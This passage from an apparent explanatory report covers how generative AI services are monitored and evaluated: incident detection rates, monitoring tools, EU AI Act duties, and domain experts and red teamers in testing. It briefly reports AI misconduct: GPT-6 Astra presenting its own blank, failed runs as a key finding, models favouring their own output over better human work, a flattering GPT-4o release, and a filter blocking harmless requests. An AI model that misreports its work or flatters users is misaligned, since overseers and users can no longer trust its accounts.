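A second explanation is that monitors built for ordinary software can't recognise a bad answer. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor replies or a content filter that blocked harmless requests. Users often reported these. But even if people had detected all of them and 13.7% of the rest, the total would be only

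14.5 + 0.855 × 13.7 ≈ 26%

This comparison is rough because the 14.5% applies only to serious incidents, but it suggests that bad answers explain only part of the gap. Most serious incidents were slow or failing services (49.8%) or failed deployments (35.7%), which conventional monitors should be able to detect.

The number of different monitors is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues take the low figure of 25.9 as a sign that generative AI services lack varied monitoring. But the figure also falls if a few oversensitive monitors report many incidents, and the high rate of false alarms suggests that some did. The way the researchers selected incidents may also have affected the figure. They found some by searching titles for words such as "GPT" and "LLM", which may be more common in titles written by customers than in those generated by an automatic monitor in a storage system.

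#### Why repairs took longer

Engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had reported them, partly because monitors' reports often linked to a troubleshooting guide. Of the incidents that monitors reported, 9.3% had to move to another team, compared with 14.3% of those that people reported. Generative AI incidents took longer to resolve than other incidents whether a monitor or a person detected them, and with or without a guide, so human detection can't be the only reason they took longer.

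Serious incidents seem to have been harder to fix in generative AI services than in other services. Engineers solved 22.4% of them with quick improvised fixes, compared with 54.7% in other services. A single symptom, such as gibberish in a reply, could come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a programming error or an unusual request. Engineers also avoided rewriting code under time pressure and often returned to an earlier version instead. Programming errors caused 21.5% of the serious generative AI incidents, but code changes resolved only 7.6%.

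### Newer incident data

Microsoft's monitoring has probably changed since February 2024, and no newer study makes the same comparison between generative AI and other services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents in large-scale language model services into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine and operations. Two people classified the incidents separately and agreed closely, with a kappa of about 0.89. The study is more useful for deciding which faults to prepare for than for judging whether monitors now catch more of them.

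*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined how 36 incidents were detected, using court documents, regulators' files, company postmortems and news reports. In 19 of them (53%), no alarm went off, and a complaint, an audit or a manual review revealed the failure. One example closely resembles the refund assistant. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's rules didn't allow. No part of the system had checked the chatbot's promise against the policy. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

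The 53% can't be generalised to all AI systems, because public records, like postmortems, over-represent serious failures that checks missed. Five of the 36 incidents were failures of evaluation itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without them, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The incidents also include some outside generative AI, such as an error by a self-driving car. The differences between categories are more informative than the total. Alarms or prompt checks caught all four infrastructure failures, but 8 of the 13 safety and legal compliance failures were silent.

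### Evidence that monitoring tools work

A company that wants better detection can buy one of dozens of monitoring tools, but few have published evidence that they work. Of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 present a monitoring method or tool:

| Evidence of effectiveness | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live use | 9 |

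The evidence is weakest for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 are grey literature, meaning material outside academic journals and conferences, and 33 of the 50 are websites for tools. On their websites, Coralogix reports that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise reports monitoring over 10 billion model outputs. These figures measure how widely companies use a tool, but not how many failures it catches or how many false alarms it raises.

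These counts depend partly on how Naveed and colleagues chose their sources. They took the first 200 results of a Google search, which probably favoured companies that advertise their products, and left out methods tested only on benchmarks, with no sign of practical use. The review is therefore a better guide to the tools on offer than to all research on monitoring. Grey literature also includes research preprints, some of which report careful experiments. A tool without a published evaluation may still work well.

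The review also found that none of the sources covers all five layers of a system, and only eight cover four. The tools are mostly good at recording data and raising alarms, but people still do much of the setting of limits and finding of causes. Many of the alarms rely on indirect signs, such as a change in customers' messages since last month, which may be harmless. Only two sources include monitoring for concept drift, where the correct answer to the same kind of request changes, for example because a shop has revised its refund policy.

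Because published evidence is scarce, the shop has to test a monitor itself. Naveed and colleagues recommend doing this with fault injection. An engineer could put last year's policy into a test copy of the document store, run a few hundred recorded requests and measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. The engineer should also check whether the alarm points to the outdated policy or only shows that the grader is flagging more replies. A second trial with two faults at once, such as an old policy and a slow payment service, would better resemble a difficult real incident.

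### The claim about seven failure modes

Bajaj cites Pandey's study as finding that no standard metric detects more than two of seven ways agents fail in production. Bajaj calls the study empirical and adds that, in one case, accuracy stayed at 0.86 to 0.88 while the variety of the output fell by a factor of 6.5. Pandey's study supports both statements much less strongly than Bajaj suggests.

The seven failures are:

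- an early mistake that later steps build on;
- a tool that returns incomplete data without an error;
- output that becomes more and more repetitive;
- different decisions on the same request through different channels;
- a correct decision with a wrong explanation;
- worse decisions when the system is under heavy load;
- gradual pursuit of a measurable target, such as clicks, at the expense of the real goal.

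The claim about two of seven comes from a table of Pandey's judgments about whether each of five measures would detect each failure, not from running the measures on real failures and counting the results. Accuracy has two entries and two other measures have one each. All four are marked as partial or delayed detection, so by Pandey's criteria no measure reliably detects any of the failures.

The result is also less surprising given the choice of measures. Two of them, ROUGE and BERTScore, compare a text with a reference answer, which a live conversation doesn't have. Another two, AgentBench and MT-Bench, are offline benchmarks, which aren't designed to monitor a system in use. Readers can learn little from the table about monitors that companies actually run, such as a check of refunds against the order database.

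Pandey's experiments cover four of the seven failures and use invented data. In the one that Bajaj cites, Pandey generated five weeks of output, reducing the number of categories from 20 to 3 while holding accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88. Neither the stable accuracy nor the fall in variety is a finding, because Pandey set the accuracy directly and the variety score is the number of categories divided by the 100 outputs in each week. Pandey also proposed measuring entropy, which is high when outputs are spread evenly over the categories. It was less dependable, and was higher in the fourth week, with only 8 categories left, than in the healthy first week (0.973 against 0.965).

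Pandey says the failures come from systems handling about a billion events a day, but gives no measurements from those systems. The list is still useful for planning a monitor. For example, the shop could send the same refund request through its website chat and its email channel and compare the decisions, or check whether wrong refunds become more common in the busiest hour.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

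The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them in use. These systems include many used in hiring and credit scoring, and some safety components of regulated products. Article 15 requires them to perform consistently throughout their lifetime and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. Under Article 72, providers must have a plan for post-market monitoring and collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

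These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but if it serves customers in the EU, data protection law already applies to the conversations it stores.

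## Domain experts, data scientists and quality-assurance teams

Monitoring can bring a doubtful conversation to the shop's attention, but people still have to decide whether it contains an error, how common the error is and what to do about it. These decisions call for different kinds of knowledge, so larger organizations usually divide them among several groups:

| Group | What it contributes | What it can easily miss alone |
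|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, such as returns specialists or doctors | Which errors matter, and what a correct result looks like | How common an error is |
| Data scientists | Samples, measurements and margins of error | Errors that nobody has defined |
| Quality-assurance staff | Tests that put every version through the same conditions | Failures that no test covers |
| Product and operations staff | Decisions on release, and the response to a failure | Faults that never appear in the figures they receive |

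In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs.

### One defect and the people who handle it

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, but its assistant counts from the date of the order. If delivery takes four days, customers who write within 26 days of delivery still get the right answer. The assistant wrongly refuses those who write on days 27 to 30, because it counts 31 to 34 days.

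A returns specialist notices that the assistant told a customer her 30-day return period would end on the 12th, when it would end on the 16th. The conversation ended with a correct refund, so a program that compares refunds with the order database would have passed it. The specialist also knows that the mistake is serious, because refusing a return on day 28 would break the shop's own terms.

A data scientist then works out how many customers it affects. About 2% of requests arrive on days 27 to 30, so a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two of them, and 13% of such samples (0.98¹⁰⁰) would contain none. The data scientist therefore takes 200 of these requests from the shop's records and replays them. If the assistant wrongly refuses 120, the overall rate is

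0.02 × 120 ÷ 200 = 1.2%

or about 120 customers a day.

Quality-assurance staff write tests for the defect, using requests on days 26, 27, 30 and 31 and both short and long delivery times. They fix the date inside the test environment so that the tests still work next month. They include day 31 because a careless repair could make the assistant accept late returns.

Meanwhile, the product manager has to choose between pausing all automatic refusals and sending only those near the deadline to a person. Operations staff make the change and write to the customers the assistant turned away. The specialist gave the data scientist a reason to look at those four days, and the data scientist gave the product manager more to go on than one odd conversation.

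### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, Singapore began a trial in which the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), paired 17 organizations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 12 of the applications served the organizations' own staff and five served outside users. The rules required an outside firm to test the whole application rather than the model alone.

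Testers used ready-made benchmarks in only five cases, mostly for general risks such as offensive content, because a standard test can't measure whether an answer agrees with a company's own documents. Most pairs needed test data made for their application, and human judgement was one of the two most common ways to assess the results.

#### Hospital reports

An application at Changi General Hospital summarised reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracted eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommended a follow-up under American guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the hospital and the consulting firm SoftServe tested it on about 100 past reports. Medical experts supplied the correct facts and recommendations. SoftServe's engineers turned the guidelines into a program, then checked the application's facts and its recommendations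 separately against the experts' answers.

The separate comparisons exposed the same kind of defect as in the shop's delivery dates. The application sometimes extracted a fact wrongly but still gave the right recommendation, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. Testing only the final recommendation would have missed these errors, which could produce wrong advice for the next patient. The testers also found that their program did not cover some unusual cases in the guidelines. According to the case study, a medical expert must stay involved so that the team understands such cases.

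The scores are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened. The case study also suggests that extracting one fact at a time was much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. That comparison is weak because the facts extracted one at a time were part of the reference answers. The sample was also small. Even if the application had made no mistakes on 100 reports, its true error rate could have been as high as 3%.

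The work took about 30 hours of staff time, and the cost of running the model was minimal. It was harder to get busy doctors to label new reports after each improvement. The case study recommends that the application show the passage each fact came from, so that a doctor can check it at a glance. It also recommends sending uncertain cases to a person.

#### Altered financial queries

The firm Resaro tested Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant. It altered 100 typical queries by injecting errors, filling in missing values and introducing mistakes in numbers and logic. The test measured whether the assistant's written account contained the right names, dates, amounts and essential instructions. An engineer can generate thousands of such alterations, but someone who knows financial investigations has to decide which instructions are essential.

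The foundation and IMDA did not ask to see any test results, so the pilot shows how the firms worked, but not how many failures they found or whether the systems improved.

#### What the pilot concluded about experts

Participants in the pilot strongly agreed that human experts are critical at every stage of testing. In an announcement carried by PR Newswire, IMDA recommends involving experts throughout an application's life because risks depend on the industry, use, culture and language. The participants' view is based on their own experience. The pilot had no comparison group that tested without experts, and many participants sell testing services.

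A mistake in the testing firms' own notes shows why a team also needs someone to check the statistics. In *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI puts the number of prompts needed to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence at about 10,000. With that many prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is only

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. A product manager who trusted the smaller figure would have more than a one-in-three chance of releasing the system without seeing the failure.

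The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes tests that last up to three months and lead to a published case study or report. Applicants must add to what the organisers already know, and passing does not count as regulatory approval. OECD's entry gives no figures on the defects found.

### Why evaluation results often lead to no change

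A team can measure a failure correctly and still not know what to do about it. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in 17 of 19 interviews with people who build products on language models. The interviewees worked in fields such as healthcare, law and education, in organizations ranging from fewer than five staff to more than 500. Fifteen described working with domain experts and 17 collected feedback from users, so a lack of experts or users was not the main obstacle.

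Some results were too vague to act on. A young Black woman told one team that its chatbot seemed patronizing. The developers had not noticed this and accepted her judgment, but they could not tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's tone or persona, shorten its replies, or reorder its questions.

Even precise results can be hard to use because many components affect a reply. A low score might come from the prompt, the model, the temperature, the document search or a combination of them. One interviewee said that finding the cause could require a separate set of tests. Another said it was sometimes easier to start over.

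In other cases, nobody had agreed on what a bad result would mean. One interviewee held a meeting to settle what her team was measuring and found that the designers, product managers and engineers had been talking about different things. They chose "groundedness", whether an answer is based on the customer's documents, because people objected to it least. When she later asked whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score, no one answered. The shop can avoid this by deciding before the test what result would delay a release, such as the assistant wrongly refusing more than 1% of the requests near the deadline.

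van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the evaluation while designing the product. For each component, the team writes down the likeliest failure, how it would notice it and what it could adjust. They also suggest asking experts to explain why an output is wrong instead of only marking it wrong. A returns specialist who writes "counts from the order date" gives the engineer a place to look, while a mark of two out of five does not.

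Their third recommendation is to change one thing at a time and measure the effect. Anthropic found the harmful brevity instruction in Claude Code in a similar way. The method can miss faults that appear only when two conditions occur together. Six components with two settings each have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and changing one component at a time from a starting point covers only seven of them. Detecting a small effect also takes hundreds or thousands of tasks per comparison.

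The study relies on what people said about their own work. One interviewee's team reported that keeping records of past evaluations had saved it weeks, but the researchers did not measure this. They recruited through professional networks, so they may have missed teams that had given up on evaluation.

### Teaching experts and chatbot developers

Researchers who observe a project can see things that interviews miss, such as an expert's role shrinking over time. For 12 weeks in summer 2025, a researcher joined a team at an American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team's three developers worked with the university's teaching consultants.

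The developers wanted recordings of real consultations as examples of good advice. But lecturers often raise personal difficulties in these meetings, and recording could have damaged their trust. The team staged a few consultations instead, which gave too little material and took a lot of editing. It then built a simulated lecturer that asked questions in writing. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, wrote replies, producing more than 130 conversations. Because this was still too little to train a model, the team generated 1,000 artificial conversations in the same style and used them without checking them directly.

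The developers also needed criteria for an automated grader. They drafted a list from published advice on good practice, then held three 90-minute workshops with two experts each. The experts made the criteria more specific and saw that the grader's scores sometimes differed from their own. But they couldn't change a criterion and see how the scores changed, so most of their edits were small. Several also found it hard to remember that they were judging the criteria, not the chatbot. They asked for the list in advance and for a way to test changes on the spot.

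When the team later asked experts to grade whole conversations, the work proved too tedious. The developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. They adjusted the automated grader until its rankings more closely matched both the experts' rankings and their own. As a result, much of the standard for the grader was the developers' impression of expert judgment. Having only experts grade a small set of new conversations could have shown how much the developers' judgments differed from the experts'.

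One of the developers estimated that criteria written without experts would score six out of ten and that experts could raise the score to about nine, but nobody measured either figure.

The team also suspected that a criterion was unimportant if most scores on it were perfect. That makes sense for comparing two models, since a criterion that both satisfy can't distinguish them, but it is risky for quality assurance. Even if every version of the refund assistant so far has verified the customer's identity, the shop needs to keep testing this in case the next version doesn't.

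The experts also had reasons to do less. One could manage only two or three simulated conversations at a time before the questions became repetitive, and suggested speaking instead of typing. The same expert joked uneasily about giving professional "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job. The experts were more willing to help because they trusted the university, and said they would have been less comfortable contributing to a commercial product. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts exactly how a developer will use their knowledge and giving them regular chances to review it. The study followed one team at one institution and ended before the chatbot went into wide use, so it can't show whether more expert grading would have prevented failures.

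### How organizations treat unwelcome findings

Managers may ignore a serious fault even when testers explain it clearly. The best account of this comes from red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to expose harmful behaviour. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did or managed this work. The same pressures can affect anyone who reports a problem shortly before a release.

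Testing usually came late. Eleven interviewees said it began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. Fixing a basic design fault at that point is expensive and delays the release. One tester recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day that the testers should let the defending team win. In a test of weather prediction software, testers got into the underlying system and interrupted its sensors. Furious managers ordered them to stop, although the defending team could not fix the weakness.

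Low rank made it harder for testers to object. One project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and in another the whole testing team was four part-time interns. Experienced testers can also be overruled when they have only an impression to set against favourable figures, as happened when OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o.

Official requirements sometimes narrowed what testers looked for. One outside expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. A harmful reply that contained none of these terms could pass. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed only to avoid being the least safe, since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

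Ren and colleagues also found that experts are poor substitutes for users. Psychologists helped to develop an AI therapy service, but their standard questionnaires confused or annoyed people when sent by a chatbot, and the team had to shorten them. Similarly, the shop's returns specialist can confirm that a reply states the policy correctly without knowing how a worried customer will read it. Close contact with developers also has a drawback, according to one interviewee, because testers who know how a model was trained look for faults where the developers expect them. This is an argument for bringing in outsiders, as the Singapore pilot did.

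More than half of the interviewees had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and the researchers found some of them through other interviewees. The study can't show how common these pressures are, and most of the accounts come from the testers' side. Its main recommendation is to start testing early and continue throughout development, which would at least make it easier to act on what testers find. The shop could also let its quality-assurance staff report to someone other than the manager responsible for the release date, and require a written reason whenever that manager overrules them.

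### Epoch AI's hand-graded test

Epoch AI, a research group, has its staff judge AI models by the standards they apply to each other. The tasks come from the group's own work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and each result is scored by the share of requirements it meets. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard expected of an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

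A month earlier, the previous versions had been close on both measures. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), and their index scores were 166 and 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A company that chose between the newer models by the index alone would not have seen the gap between them on Epoch's tasks.

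In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A check of the report's format or arithmetic could have missed this error, but a researcher would ask why so many answers were blank.

A result that meets 65% of the requirements is not 65% of the way to being usable, since Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would reject or revise every such result from an employee. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. The tasks come from one organization, so the models might rank differently on tasks from a law firm or a shop.

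Epoch's test differs from the index in both its tasks and its graders. Either could explain the 17-point gap, so the gap doesn't prove that people grade better than software. To isolate the effect of the graders, Epoch would need to have an automated grader score the same work against the same requirements. However, Hong reports that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to doubt that models could have replaced the staff in Epoch's test.

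### Whether mixed teams find more failures

None of these studies compared how many failures a mixed team and a uniform team found in the same system in the same number of hours. Their evidence for mixed teams is mostly reported experience. The Changi hospital test shows that expert answers and a program can together expose errors hidden behind correct advice, but it does not show that another team would have missed them.

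The evidence that different checks miss different things is stronger. In Amazon's study of simulated customers, a database check showed that the task had failed in more than half of the conversations that people rated satisfactory. Claude Code users noticed a decline that automated tests had missed. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees described the opposite case, where developers saw a bug but the user was delighted with the result.

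Different blind spots help only if they are different enough. Suppose an expert finds 60% of a system's defects and a lay tester finds 40%. If their chances of missing a defect are independent, together they find

1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76%

The mixed pair finds more defects than the expert alone, but two experts who each find 60% and have independent blind spots would find 84% (1 − 0.4²). But experts with the same training probably miss many of the same defects. If the second expert adds only 5 percentage points, the two experts find 65%, and the mixed pair is better. Comparing a mixed team with a single expert doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of an extra person.

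The shop could run a fair comparison itself by planting perhaps 40 defects in a test copy of the assistant, including wrong policies, confusing replies and faulty tool calls. Several pairs of returns specialists, pairs of ordinary customers and mixed pairs would each test it for the same number of hours, and an automated test suite would get the same budget. The shop would count the distinct defects and false reports from each, and calculate the cost per defect. Testers who think like the person who planted the defects have an advantage, so the shop should also record who first finds each real defect over the following months.

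#### What expert time can buy

Expert grading is too expensive for some measurements. Reliably detecting a 3-point drop in success rate between two versions requires grading 2,900 conversations from each. A returns specialist who needs five minutes per conversation would take more than 480 hours. In about 17 hours, though, the same specialist could grade 200 conversations and estimate a success rate near 80% to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to expose a badly broken version. The consulting firm PwC therefore overstates the difficulty when it calls statistically meaningful results from human assessment "nearly impossible" in its contribution to the Singapore pilot's notes.

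Specialists' time is probably more useful earlier on, when they can define errors and check the automated grader. The six experts spent only nine hours in total in the university team's workshops, not counting preparation and follow-up. PwC likewise recommends that experts check a smaller sample to make sure the grader works as intended.

#### When the groups disagree

A more varied group of reviewers also disagrees in more ways. A returns specialist may consider a reply correct, a customer-service manager may find it cold, and a lawyer may think it promises too much. All three can be right because they are judging different qualities. If the shop averages their marks, a friendly reply with an unlawful promise could score as well as a lawful but slightly stiff one. The shop should record accuracy, tone and legal risk separately, and let the lawyer overrule the others only on legal risk.

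Some disagreements remain even when everyone judges the same quality. If a disagreement comes from a gap in the policy, such as whether a return counts from the day the customer writes or the day the parcel arrives, the product manager has to decide the rule. Quality-assurance staff can then add a test for it, record the date and reason for the decision, and update the test if the shop later changes the rule.
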